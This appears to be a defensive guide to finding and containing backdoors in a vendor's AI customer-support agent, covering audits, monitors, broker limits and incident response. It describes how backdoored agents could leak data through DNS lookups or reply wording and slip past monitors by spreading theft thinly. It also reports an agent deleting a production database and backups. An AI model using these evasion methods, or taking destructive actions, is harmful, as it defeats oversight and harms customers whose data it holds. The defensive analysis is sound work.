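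Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues (2016) built such a program, *TriggerScope*, for Android apps. It looked for conditions on the time, the phone's location or the text of a message. It detected all the malicious apps in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.38% of ordinary ones. Samhi and Bartel rebuilt it and ran it on more than 500,000 apps for *On the (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps* (2021). To get a similarly low rate of false alarms, they had to remove about 90% of the sensitive actions from the list, which would also make the program miss many real triggers.

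An attacker can encrypt the payload with a key derived from the trigger, or have the harness download the payload later. Both leave traces an auditor can ask about, such as an unexplained encrypted block or a download from an unfamiliar server.

This kind of analysis can't find a backdoor in the weights. The harness looks up whichever account the model requests, so the same line of code runs for a legitimate lookup and a malicious one. The code contains no suspicious condition to find, because the condition is encoded in the model's weights. The auditor can still check what the harness lets the model do. For example, if the code refuses to look up any account other than the email sender's, a backdoor in the model can't use the lookup to read other accounts.

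### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Reading the source code is of limited use if the program on the server doesn't match it. In the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) with two hidden additions. The first added a secret password to the login program whenever the compiler compiled it. The second put both additions into each new version of the compiler. Thompson could then delete them from the compiler's source code, and every later version would still contain them. Anyone who read the source code of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong.

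David A. Wheeler's reply, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), checks a suspect compiler using a second, unrelated one. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The resulting program should do what the source code says, though it won't match the suspect file because the two compilers produce different machine code. The auditor then uses this program to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with and always gives the same output for the same input, the result should match the suspect file exactly. An attacker would have to tamper with both compilers in compatible ways to escape detection. Wheeler later used the method on GCC, a widely used compiler, and caught a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

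An exact match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to read that source code. Many harnesses are written in Python or JavaScript, which vendors can ship as source code. The auditor then has to worry more about the program that runs the code and the libraries the code loads. The method has no equivalent for a model, because retraining rarely produces exactly the same weights. The clean comparison model in Pallakonda and colleagues' weight audit is a rough substitute, but it can show only that the suspect model's weights have changed by an unusually large amount.

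### What a buyer can ask for

The support agent's vendor can open its harness to an auditor, but it probably rents the model from another company and doesn't have the weights. It would have to ask that company for an audit of the model.

An audit that the model company has already commissioned may not cover hidden behaviour, because the auditor could check only controls, such as who may change the training data, and not scan any model for triggers. The audit also wouldn't cover the vendor's harness.

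The buyer can put its own terms in the contract.

| Term | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Scope | The whole agent: weights, adapter, chat template, standing instructions, memory, tools, harness code and build system |
| Identity | The hash of every file the auditor examined, to compare with what the vendor runs |
| Access | The weights and harness code, plus the training data and recipe for any training the vendor did itself |
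| Methods | The name and settings of each method, and the kinds of trigger and payload it can find |
| Repetition | A new check of every part that changes in a release, and of the whole agent when the model changes |
| Result | What the auditor found, what they couldn't examine and which methods failed to run |

As Matsuoka argues, the audit has to cover the whole agent, not just the model. The auditor should also examine the exact model file that the vendor runs. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that someone compressing a model for release could add a backdoor, which an audit of the original model would miss.

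The buyer should also ask the auditor to plant a few backdoors in copies of the vendor's model and report how many each method finds. Published detection rates come from models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and mostly from text-only payloads. A test on the vendor's own model, with payloads that misuse its tools, would be much better evidence.

If the inspection is clean, the auditor can then report examining certain files on a certain date, using methods that found, say, 17 of 20 planted backdoors, and finding no others. This doesn't prove that the agent has no backdoor. Suppose the team puts the chance of a backdoor in the weights at 1 in 1,000. If every likely backdoor resembled the 41 with fixed replies in Microsoft's tests, a clean scan would lower that chance to about 1 in 8,000. If only a tenth of them did, and the scanner missed all the others, the chance after a clean scan would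 still be about 1 in 1,100.

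## Monitoring the agent's actions in use

A backdoor can pass every test and inspection, but to do harm through the customer's systems, the support agent still has to look up accounts, change them or send email. Each of those actions leaves a record, so the team can look for the backdoor's payload in the records without knowing the trigger.

### Where the customer can watch

| Observation point | What it records | What it misses |
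|---|---|---|
| Database log | Every record the agent reads or changes, with the time and the token | Why the agent needed the record, and where the data went next |
| Mail system | The recipients, text and attachments of every email | Data disguised as ordinary wording |
| Network log | The address, time and size of each connection | The contents of encrypted traffic |
| Name-resolution log | Every domain name that the customer's machines look up | Lookups made on the vendor's machines |
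| Tool gateway | Each tool call and its result, next to the ticket it belongs to | Anything the agent does without the customer's tools |

A tool gateway is a program that the customer puts between the agent and its tools. The harness sends each call to the gateway, which records it and passes it on to the database or mail server. The gateway can also group calls by ticket and check each call before it runs. It works only if the agent's token is accepted only by the gateway. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the harness can query the database directly.

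With a hosted agent, the customer can't observe what happens to a record after a legitimate lookup. In the lost parcel example, the database sends the account record to the vendor's server. The harness puts it in a prompt, sends the prompt to the model's provider and may save part of it to memory. An intruder at the vendor could copy the record at any of these points, and the customer's logs would show only one legitimate lookup.

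A customer that installs the package can log all outgoing connections from its machines. But the harness still has to send prompts to a remote model, and Li and colleagues warn that stolen data can leave the same way. This would be hard to spot in the logs because the destination is approved, the traffic is encrypted, and large volumes are normal. The customer can read the traffic only if the harness accepts a proxy that decrypts it.

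### SilentCall's two-stage monitor

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor to detect their own date-triggered backdoor from the agent's tool calls and conversations alone. It checks whether each call is dangerous in itself and whether the user's request justifies it.

A small, fast classifier answers the first question by labelling each call safe, warning or critical. It has 66 million weights and takes about 4 milliseconds per call. The researchers trained it on 11,671 labelled calls, none of which contained the payload. Critical calls go to a second, slower language model, the judge, which reads the conversation up to that point. The judge allows a call only if it directly serves the request or is a proportionate step towards doing so.

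The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 calls that ran commands on a computer, of which 6,826 were legitimate and 3,181 were malicious.

| Monitor | Malicious calls detected | False-positive rate | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With a judge of 0.8 billion weights | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |
| With a judge of 2 billion weights | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
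| With OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the judge with 2 billion weights, which detected every malicious call, had a 1.73% false-positive rate and needs no outside service. However, all 3,181 malicious calls carried the same payload, in different conversations, so the 100% detection rate is little evidence of how well the judge would detect other payloads. The false-positive rate is better evidence, because the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands.

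Some of the classifier's false alarms were clear mistakes, such as flagging a command that only lists open files. Others were reasonable, such as flagging a command that schedules a program to run later, which can be either legitimate work or an attack. No cut-off could perfectly separate legitimate calls from malicious ones, because one legitimate call got a higher danger score than any malicious call.

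The support agent would need a different first stage. Looking up an account is never dangerous in itself, so detection would depend mostly on the judge comparing each lookup with the ticket. The customer can run this comparison for a hosted agent without the vendor's help, because the account holder's email is in the customer's own mailbox. But the judge is also a language model, so an attacker who sends the trigger by email could add a sentence meant to persuade the judge.

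The judge can also give a wrong reason for a correct decision. In one case, the judge with 2 billion weights correctly blocked a call, but the destination it gave as its reason appeared only in the standing instructions.

### The false-alarm calculation

A false-positive rate of 1.73% sounds low, but the support agent makes 20,000 calls a day:

```
false alarms a day = 20,000 × 0.0173 = 346
share of alarms that are real, with one bad call = 1 / (1 + 346) ≈ 0.3%
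```

At five minutes per alarm, reviewing one day's alarms would take about 29 hours. Reviewers who find nothing wrong 346 times are also likely to dismiss a genuine alarm.

An alarm is still strong evidence that a call is malicious, because a malicious call is about 58 times as likely to raise one as a legitimate call (100% versus 1.73%). But malicious calls are so rare that a flagged call is still unlikely to be malicious. The team can improve on this by checking only the calls where a payload could do the most harm.

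For theft, the relevant calls are those that send data out. The support agent sends about 6,700 replies a day, and ordinary code can clear most of them by checking that the reply goes to the address on the account and contains no name, address or account number from anyone else's record. Suppose this leaves 500 calls a day that send data out in less predictable ways, such as forwarding a complaint to a courier.

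| Calls checked each day | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real, with one bad call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 16.35% | 3,270 | 0.03% |
| 20,000 | 1.73% | 346 | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.67% | 134 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 1.73% | About 9 | About 10% |

A person can review nine alarms properly in under an hour. The real error rate on these 500 calls would probably be higher than 1.73%, because the code has already cleared the easy ones. The narrower check also misses payloads that damage records without sending anything out, so the team needs a separate rule for updates, such as a limit on how many accounts the agent may change in an hour.

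### Detectors trained on behaviour traces

A monitor can also judge a whole task at once, using the agent's behaviour trace. The trace records everything the agent did during the task, including the tools it used, their order, how long each step took and how much data went in and out.

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, November 2025) tested detectors on 1,198 traces from agents running on six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Half the traces were malicious. Each detector used 51 measurements per trace, such as the number of files read and the longest pause between steps.

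Detectors averaged 92.7% accuracy on new traces from the model they had trained on, but only 49.2% on traces from the other five models. That is no better than chance, since there were equal numbers of clean and malicious traces. Timing was a large part of the problem, because half of the timing measurements varied widely from model to model. Some of that variation may come from the providers' servers and networks, which the experiment couldn't separate from the models.

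When Sanna trained one detector on all six models and gave it the name of the model behind each trace as an input, accuracy rose to 90.6%. Most of the gain came from the wider training data, since the same detector reached 89.8% without the model's name. This helps customers of hosted agents, who may not know which model they are using. A detector could still fail without warning if the vendor switched to a model outside the training data.

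Sanna made the malicious traces in two ways, neither of which put a backdoor in the model's weights. In one, the agent's instructions included three to five examples of stealing data when a request contained a word such as "confidential". In the other, altered versions of the agent's tools sent everything they read to a simulated outside address.

Sanna also kept a malicious trace only if at least two of its measurements differed from the normal average by more than one standard deviation, so the accuracy figures apply to attacks already known to look unusual. Agents with the planted examples read about 12 files per task on average, compared with two for clean agents. A payload that read only one extra file might not have qualified for the test.

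Even so, the detector raised many false alarms. Sanna estimates that with 10,000 tasks a day, 100 of them malicious, it would miss about seven attacks and flag about 703 innocent tasks. At the same 7.1% false-positive rate, it would flag about 475 of the support agent's tickets a day.

Token probabilities give an even weaker signal. Some defences for chat models look for words that the model gives a suspiciously high probability, as if it had memorised them. Feng and colleagues tried this on backdoored agents by comparing their probabilities with those of a reference model. The attacker's target words were only slightly more probable on average, and not consistently. The method separated backdoored runs from clean ones only modestly better than chance.

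Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent's harmful action can come several steps after the trigger, mixed in with ordinary reasoning and tool results. They recommend judging the whole sequence of actions. The customer of a closed agent would rarely have the model's output probabilities, but it can put together the sequence from its own logs.

### Behavioural attestation

The detectors described so far estimate how suspicious an action looks. Li and colleagues propose behavioural attestation, which checks each action against limits written in advance and produces signed evidence of what the software does. Hardware attestation, by contrast, identifies the software on a machine.

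The AEGIS system gives each agent a profile that lists the files it may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may use and the amount of data it may send. A small program in the machine's operating system records every file the agent opens, every connection it makes and every program it starts. Once a second, it signs this record and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, they may be passing data along so that neither looks suspicious alone.

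AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in the experiment, in all three trials of each. Detection took about half a second, and by then the agent had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is enough to leak a password but only a very small part of a database. None of the four simpler defences that the researchers compared it with caught more than two of the attacks.

AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 legitimate actions, but by the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 7%. In a controlled version of the test, it caught only three of the four attacks without its list of known prompt-injection phrases, which would not help against a backdoor.

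AEGIS needs a trustworthy operating system. It also needs a good profile, because it never treats an action that the profile allows as a violation. It has to run on the agent's machine, so only the vendor could use it on a hosted agent. The customer can instead check the agent's actions against a profile at its gateway. For each ticket, the profile might let the support agent access only the sender's account, make up to two updates and send one reply to the address on file. Ordinary code can enforce these limits, and most tickets would stay within them.

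### Name-resolution logs

Data can also leave through domain name lookups, which few organisations monitor. Before a program can contact a website, it sends the site's name to a server called a resolver, which returns a numerical address. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it forwards the query until it reaches a server run by the owner of the name. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive stolen data as part of the names that a victim looks up, without the victim connecting to the attacker's machine.

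Haryati and Zychlinski built a backdoored model that leaked data through DNS lookups. Even behind a firewall that dropped all other outgoing traffic, it sent out a fake secret in five of six tool-call formats. They confirmed this by reconstructing the secret from the resolver's log alone.

Next, they set the resolver to answer only for approved domains. The model tried again, but nothing left the network, and the log recorded the refused lookups, including the secret they contained. The attack's output was misleading in both experiments. It indicated success after the resolver had refused every lookup, and in one earlier case it showed nothing although the secret had got out. Investigators should therefore rely on the resolver's log rather than the agent's account.

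Logs are useful only if somebody reads them or sets an alarm on them. Warning signs include very long names, random-looking letters and sudden bursts of lookups. Sending out a short secret takes only a few lookups, so an alarm based on volume alone would probably miss it. Haryati and Zychlinski also recommend comparing the first tool call of each conversation with the agent's usual first call, because their payload ran at that point. An attacker who knew about this check could delay the payload until a later call.

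If the vendor hosts the agent, the agent's DNS lookups go through the vendor's resolver, where the customer can't see them. The customer can still see lookups made by its own mail server, which has to look up a recipient's domain before it can deliver an email. A payload could hide data in the domain part of an invented address, and the data would reach the attacker even if the email was never delivered. The team should log the mail server's lookups and look more closely at any recipient domain that nobody has written to before.

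### Canary secrets

A canary secret is a fake credential or record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Haryati and Zychlinski describe two ways it can raise an alarm. A service can report any attempt to log in with a fake key, however the key was stolen. The team can also catch a theft as it happens by finding the encoded key in a resolver's log, but this only works if the key was sent out through that channel.

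The first kind of alarm can reveal a theft inside the vendor's systems. The Drift thief searched stolen support tickets for passwords and keys. If one of those tickets had contained a fake key, the thief might have tried it, alerting its owner within hours.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance that a thief who picks one credential at random will set off the alarm:

```
P(alarm) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)
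```

Here *k* is the number of fake credentials, *m* is the number of real ones, and β is the chance that the alarm fails. With nine fake credentials and one real one, a reliable alarm would catch the thief 90% of the time. The chance of catching the thief can fall to zero if the thief can tell which credential is real, for example because the harness's settings show which one is in use.

Decoys also have to look real. *PHANTOM* (2026) compared decoys made from a standard template with decoys written to match a particular organisation's naming habits. Scanning models would have flagged 39.1% of the template decoys as fake, but only 13% of the tailored ones.

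Fake account records work the same way. Suppose the customer's database has 50,000 real accounts and 100 fake ones, and a payload copies 50 accounts at random. The chance that it reads at least one fake is only about 10%, and the team would need roughly 2,400 fakes to raise that to 90%. A payload that exported the whole database would read every fake, but one that looked up a single chosen person would read none. The team also has to keep the fakes out of ordinary search results, or the agent will trigger false alarms when it looks for a real customer with a similar name.

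### A payload that resembles ordinary work

A careful attacker would try to make the payload fit the task. Pallakonda and colleagues' smallest judge missed two malicious calls, both in conversations where the user had asked about cloud-storage credentials. The payload used the same commands as the real task, and the judge's output described one of the uploads as a reasonable step. The two larger judges blocked both calls, but they might have missed a better-disguised payload.

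The attacker could email the support agent, "My sister and I share a delivery address, so please check her order as well." This gives the agent an apparent reason to open a second account. The judge would have to decide whether the sender is telling the truth, but neither the email nor the tool call contains enough information to do so. A rule that the agent may open only the sender's account would flag the lookup, but it would also flag every honest request of the same kind.

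An attacker can also spread the theft over many small actions. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in web pages to make an agent send out a secret key, either in one request or in four fragments. A check of the first request alone found sensitive data in 96.7% of the single-request runs but only 26.3% of the fragmented runs. Part of that drop came from failed attacks, because only about 77% of the fragmented runs sent anything to the attacker, compared with 99% of the single-request runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply looked harmless.

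The experiment used one small model and prompt injection, so it doesn't show how well a trained backdoor would split up a secret. Lan and colleagues recommend comparing requests with one another, since a four-character fragment means little by itself.

The support agent's team could add up lookups over several days in the same way. Suppose honest mistakes, such as a mistyped order number, lead the agent to open a wrong account 34 times on an average day. If the mistakes are independent, the daily count typically varies by about six, so a payload that adds five lookups a day won't stand out. But the extra lookups accumulate faster than the random variation. If the payload adds *r* lookups a day, and the team waits until the extra is three times the usual variation, then:

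```
days until detection     ≈ 9 × 34 / r²
accounts copied by then  ≈ 9 × 34 / r
```

If the payload adds five lookups a day, detection takes about 12 days, and the thief reaches about 60 accounts in that time. If it adds one a day, detection takes 306 days and the thief reaches 306 accounts, so stealing more slowly yields more. These figures assume that the normal rate never changes. A software update or a busy season that raised the number of honest mistakes by 15% would look exactly like the payload that adds five lookups a day.

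For numbers this small, reading the tickets works better than statistics. With five malicious lookups a day, the team would have about 39 wrong-account lookups to review, which would take a little over three hours at five minutes each. The reviewer checks whether anything in the ticket, such as a mistyped order number, explains the lookup. A lookup with no explanation deserves an investigation.

The hardest payload to detect would make no extra lookups. When an account holder wrote in, the agent would open that person's record as usual, and the payload would then copy it inside the vendor's systems. Every call would fit its ticket, so the judge, the profile and the daily count would all fail to raise an alarm. At 6,700 tickets a day, the thief could collect a large part of the database within weeks.

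Fake account holders could still expose this theft, but only if the agent reads their records, so the team would give each one a working email address and occasionally write to the support desk in their names about a late parcel. For each fake account, the gateway could give the vendor a different address from the one in the customer's own database. If a stranger later wrote to the address that only the vendor had received, the team would know that the data had leaked from the vendor or one of its suppliers. This method would miss the theft if the thief never used that address.

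## Limiting the damage and responding to an alarm

Testing and monitoring can't guarantee that the support agent has no backdoor, so the team also has to limit what a backdoor could do. Matsuoka gives five conditions for stealing data through an agent. The agent must have access to a secret, something must trigger the backdoor, the agent must have the authority to act, the data must have a way out, and somebody must be able to receive and decode it. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails.

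The team can restrict the agent's access, authority and channels for sending data out without finding the backdoor. These restrictions are possible even though the team doesn't know the trigger and can't control who might be waiting for the data.

If the agent is an installed package, a firewall can block every destination except those the agent needs. With a hosted agent, any record the agent reads is already on the vendor's servers, which have their own internet connection. Matsuoka describes an attack called ShadowLeak, in which researchers hid an instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from the user's inbox. The request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and company network might have had no record of it. The most useful way to limit a hosted agent is therefore to restrict what it can read.

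### Cut sets for a destructive attack

Matsuoka reasons similarly about the undocumented attack on many organisations at once. The attack's six shared conditions are a hidden rule, the rule's survival, a trigger, authority to act, an important target within reach, and a failed recovery.

The attack also has to reach many agents, which it can do in three ways. The rule can come with a popular release, or an attacker can add it later through something the agents share, such as a memory store. In both cases the attacker then has to deliver the trigger widely. The third way is for infected agents to pass the attack on to other agents.

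A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks every route. It is minimal if leaving out any member would reopen a route.

| What the defender removes | Why this blocks the attack |
|---|---|
| Any one of the six shared conditions | All three routes need it |
| Wide delivery of the trigger, and spread between agents | The first two routes need the delivery, and the third needs the spread |
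| Poisoned releases, later additions, and spread between agents | Each removal blocks one route |

This shows why some sensible defences are incomplete. A vendor that scans every release perfectly has blocked only one of the three routes.

A single customer can't stop an attack from reaching other organisations, but it only has to remove one of the six shared conditions on its own systems. To remove the hidden rule, its survival or its trigger, the customer would have to find or recognise something hidden. It can deal with the other three through permissions, separation and backups. Protected backups don't prevent the first deletion, but they can keep the loss from becoming permanent.

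The result assumes that the agent has no way around the control, such as an old token that the database still accepts directly.

### Limits for the support agent

The tool gateway that records the agent's calls can also restrict them. If it holds the database and mail credentials itself and carries out only the calls its rules allow, it becomes a broker. The vendor then has a token that works only at the broker, so anyone who steals it faces the same limits as the agent.

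| Limit | Rule for the support agent | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Records per task | It can open only the sender's account, and sees only the fields it needs | It can't help with a relative's order |
| Secrets in a broker | It never receives the database or mail credentials | The customer has another system to maintain, and the agent stops if that system fails |
| Named destinations | It can reply only to the sender's address on file | Staff have to contact couriers and answer people who write from a new address |
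| Reading separate from sending | The agent chooses a standard reply, and the customer's own program fills it in and sends it | Replies are less personal, and staff handle unusual tickets |
| Approval | A person approves any email to an outside company | Those emails wait for staff |
| Volume | It can open at most 700 accounts an hour | Tickets wait during an exceptional rush |
| Protected backups | Neither the agent nor the broker can alter or delete backups | The customer pays for extra storage and a separate system |

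If the broker relied on the harness to identify the account for each ticket, an altered harness could name any account. The customer's mail server should instead number each incoming email, and the broker should open only that sender's account until the ticket closes. The mail server must also check that the sender's address is genuine, because otherwise an attacker could open someone's account by forging an email from them.

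The destination rule has a similar gap, because the agent can update accounts. A payload could replace an account holder's email address with the attacker's and then send a reply to the "address on file". To prevent this, the broker should use the address that was on file when the ticket arrived. It should also ask for confirmation from the old address before accepting a new one. Account holders who have lost access to their old mailbox would then need help from staff.

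A volume cap is weak on its own because it has to allow for the busiest normal hour. At 700 accounts an hour, a payload could still copy all 50,000 accounts in about three days. The limit on records per task is much tighter, so the cap mainly protects against mistakes in the other rules.

There is some evidence of how well an agent can work when data is separated from actions. Matsuoka cites CaMeL, a research system that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data and controls where the data can go. It completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantee in place. But a backdoor in the model that writes the trusted instructions could undermine this design. The separation also helps little if a compromised vendor's servers both handle the data and take the actions, which is why the customer's own program does the sending in the table.

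The Australian Signals Directorate advises that the operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It recommends requiring approval where mistakes would do serious harm, such as for sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The approver should see the exact call that the broker will carry out, not the agent's description of it. Approving 500 calls a day at one minute each would occupy one person full-time. The customer can reduce the number of approvals needed by making more actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted records for 30 days.

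An agent can destroy backups even if nobody has tampered with it. In May 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the production database and its backups, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

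Backups also have to cover a longer period than it takes to notice a problem. If a payload changed one delivery address a day for 60 days, every backup from the last 30 days would contain wrong addresses. The database should therefore keep the old value whenever the agent changes a record, so staff can undo the agent's changes without losing everyone else's.

### Why instructions to the agent are not enough

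Writing these limits into the agent's instructions would be simpler. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) tested how well such instructions work by giving agents a tool that supposedly reported a computer's status but actually ran an attacker's command. An ordinary request could lead an agent to use the tool.

Without a warning, the agents failed to refuse the tool in 90.6% of runs. A label telling them to inspect the tool's code first, and not to use the tool if they couldn't, cut this rate to 9.4%. But when the agents' memory also contained a false note that the user had approved the tool, the rate rose to 61.7%. Adding a statement that the memory was unverified lowered it to 4.4%. Whether the label or the false memory had more influence depended on the model.

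Han considers such labels useful but no substitute for permissions or sandboxing. The attacker in the experiment couldn't alter the harness or the model, but an intruder at the vendor might delete the label or train the model to ignore it.

Matsuoka reports a similar difference in an experiment on attacks that spread between agents. A written warning cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, while a sandbox stopped the full chain of infection. But none of the 82 public configurations the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on.

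### What the agent can still do within its limits

Some harmful actions would comply with every rule. The agent could tell account holders that the refund period has ended when it hasn't, and the broker would allow the message because it is a permitted reply to a permitted address. The agent could also change the delivery address on the sender's own account so that a parcel goes to the attacker. A confirmation email to the account holder would help catch the address change, but the customer would have to check a sample of replies to find the false refund answers.

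An attacker can also be a genuine account holder. Suppose the agent stores a card number from one ticket, and the attacker then asks about a parcel. The agent could hide the number in the wording of its replies, such as "Hello" for 0 and "Hi" for 1. A 16-digit number takes about 53 such choices, so three replies with 20 choices each would be enough. Standard replies leave much less room for this, and the broker could withhold card numbers altogether.

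The limits also don't stop a payload from copying each properly opened record inside a hosted vendor's systems. Each copied record is worth less to a thief if the broker supplies only a name and a delivery address. But the agent must see an address to redirect a parcel, so the customer can't remove this risk entirely.

### The response, in order

Before an alarm occurs, the team should decide who can suspend the agent. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a system offline can take an hour. In that hour, the support agent would make about 830 calls. CISA, the US cyber-security agency, advises organisations to name the people authorised to contain an attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

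The team suspends the agent by blocking it at the broker, which doesn't require the vendor's help. If the agent is an installed package, the team also disconnects its machine from the network but leaves it running, because switching it off could erase evidence in memory. Staff then have to handle the agent's tickets. At five minutes each, a normal day's tickets would fill about 70 eight-hour shifts, so most of the vendor's customers would need to answer urgent tickets first and send the rest a holding reply.

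Stopping the agent doesn't cancel its credentials, so the team revokes the access tokens, the refresh token and the original permission, and ends any open sessions. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends also searching for anything the agent left behind. For the support agent, this could include a mail-forwarding rule, a newly approved application or a note for another agent.

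The team preserves the logs by turning off automatic deletion and copying the broker, database, mail and network logs to storage that neither the agent nor the vendor can change. On the same day, it asks the vendor in writing to keep its own records.

The team **replaces exposed secrets**, including every password or key that the agent could read, even one that an account holder pasted into a ticket. The team creates the new ones on a clean machine and doesn't give any to the suspended agent.

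**The team lists the agent's actions since the last trusted version.** If it last approved a version 14 days ago, it has about 280,000 calls to check. Ordinary code can set aside most of the calls that match their tickets. Staff sort the rest into calls that may have leaked records, changes to reverse and messages whose recipients need a warning. If the evidence points to a component that hasn't changed since the agent's first day, the team can no longer rely on the earlier approval and has to start the list from that first day.

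Matsuoka advises rebuilding the agent's memory and configuration from a trusted source, because an old copy of the memory may contain the malicious instruction. Other agents that share the memory must not copy the instruction back into it. The vendor of a hosted agent would have to do this work, and the support agent would lose any useful notes whose origin nobody could establish.

**Questioning the vendor.** The team asks which versions handled its tickets, who could change them, whether an intruder reached the token store and whether other customers have seen anything similar. It also asks for the vendor's record of the suspicious calls, including the full prompts and the model's outputs. If the vendor has no record of a call that appears in the team's logs, somebody may have used a stolen token or edited the vendor's record. If the harness sent a call that the model never produced, the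 harness is the likely source. A compromised vendor could falsify all of this, so the team compares each answer with its own logs.

Before the team reconnects the agent, the vendor should identify the cause and show that it has removed it. The team then replays the recorded attack in staging to check that its monitors now raise an alarm and the broker blocks the calls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guidance from US agencies also recommends checking the logs, the list of allowed destinations and the shutdown mechanism before a restart. The team then gives the agent new credentials and restores its permissions a few at a time, much as Cloudflare reconnected its outside services under stricter controls.

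### An alarm that cannot be reproduced

Suppose the broker logs that the agent tried to open a stranger's account, and nothing in the ticket explains why. The team reruns the ticket 20 times in staging, and the agent behaves properly each time.

This can happen when an agent without a backdoor makes a random mistake. It can also happen with a backdoored agent if the trigger date has passed, the agent's memory has changed or the attacker has removed the payload.

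The failed reruns are therefore only weak evidence against a backdoor. A random mistake that occurs once in 200 runs would fail to appear in 20 reruns about 90% of the time. Suppose that, if there is a backdoor, the chance that the team has failed to recreate its trigger is 70%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. If the team put the chance of a compromise at 5% before the reruns, it should now put it at about 4%.

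The team can choose its response by comparing costs. Suppose a theft would cost $2 million. Suspending the agent for a day costs $20,000 and prevents the theft. Restricting it to simple tickets, with staff approving its replies, costs $2,000 and prevents 80% of the loss.

| Chance of a compromise | Expected cost of carrying on | Expected cost of restricting | Expected cost of suspending |
|---|---|---|---|
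| 0.1% | $2,000 | $2,400 | $20,000 |
| 4% | $80,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $42,000 | $20,000 |

With these figures, restricting the agent is the cheapest choice when the chance of a compromise is between about 0.1% and 4.5%. If the chance is higher, the team should suspend the agent. The estimates are rough, but they show that the team doesn't have to prove a compromise before acting. The team should also set a date for the next decision, because the costs of restriction add up and staff may start to approve replies without reading them.

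Meanwhile, the vendor may be able to determine, without more reruns, whether the lookup was a random mistake. If it has kept the full prompt and can obtain the model's output probabilities, it can calculate how likely the lookup was. A probability of 1 in 200 would fit a random mistake, while 99% would mean that something in the prompt or the weights strongly favoured the lookup. If the vendor can't produce the prompt, the team should leave the case open and keep the tighter limits. A second unexplained lookup under similar conditions would be a good reason to suspend the agent.

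### Official guidance

The May guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK is the most relevant to a customer. The agencies recommend requiring approval for risky actions, automatically cutting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and being able to return to an earlier version. They say that agents should have no write access to logs and that a person should review any request to delete logs. They also advise organisations to test their plans for containing a compromised agent and recovering afterwards. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that people should review and approve what agents do, particularly where third-party services are involved.

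NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with CISA and the National Security Agency, gives ten voluntary practices. It recommends a strict list of allowed network destinations, a monitored gateway and a fast way to stop an agent. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.

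The document covers "control incidents", in which an agent significantly breaches its limits without being instructed to. It treats a deliberately backdoored model's actions as instructed by an adversary, so a backdoor wouldn't count as the main cause of a control incident. The support agent's customer would handle a theft as an ordinary cyber-security incident, using its usual response and reporting procedures, but could still borrow the document's practices for containing the agent.

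CISA's newest related alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), is about attackers who use their own agents, but its advice to give every account and program only the permissions it needs also applies to a vendor's agent.

### Contract terms on notice and logs

The customer's response will depend partly on how soon the vendor reports a problem. TechRadar reports two long delays after AI developers' own agents broke into outside systems. OpenAI notified Australia after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach of three companies. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. If such a customer were told after 84 days, it would have six days to save its earliest logs of the incident, and after four months those logs would be gone.

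The periods in this table are suggestions for the support agent's contract.

| Term | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Notice of a break-in | A warning within 24 hours of suspecting one, sent to a contact who is always available |
| Suppliers | The same duty for the model provider and any other company that handles the customer's data |
| Log retention | One year of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and version numbers |
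| Log access | The customer's own records within two days of a request, with times and call numbers that match its own logs |
| Preservation | An immediate stop to deletion when the customer asks |
| Investigation | Answers from the vendor's engineers, and access for an outside investigator after a serious incident |
| Suspension | The right to cut off the agent at any time without a penalty |

The notice period should start when the vendor first suspects a breach, because confirming what an intruder stole may take weeks. Some early warnings will be wrong, so the team should be prepared to restrict the agent for a few days and then find that nothing happened. The customer should also have the right to suspend the agent without owing the vendor money, because staff may otherwise hesitate to act on weak evidence.

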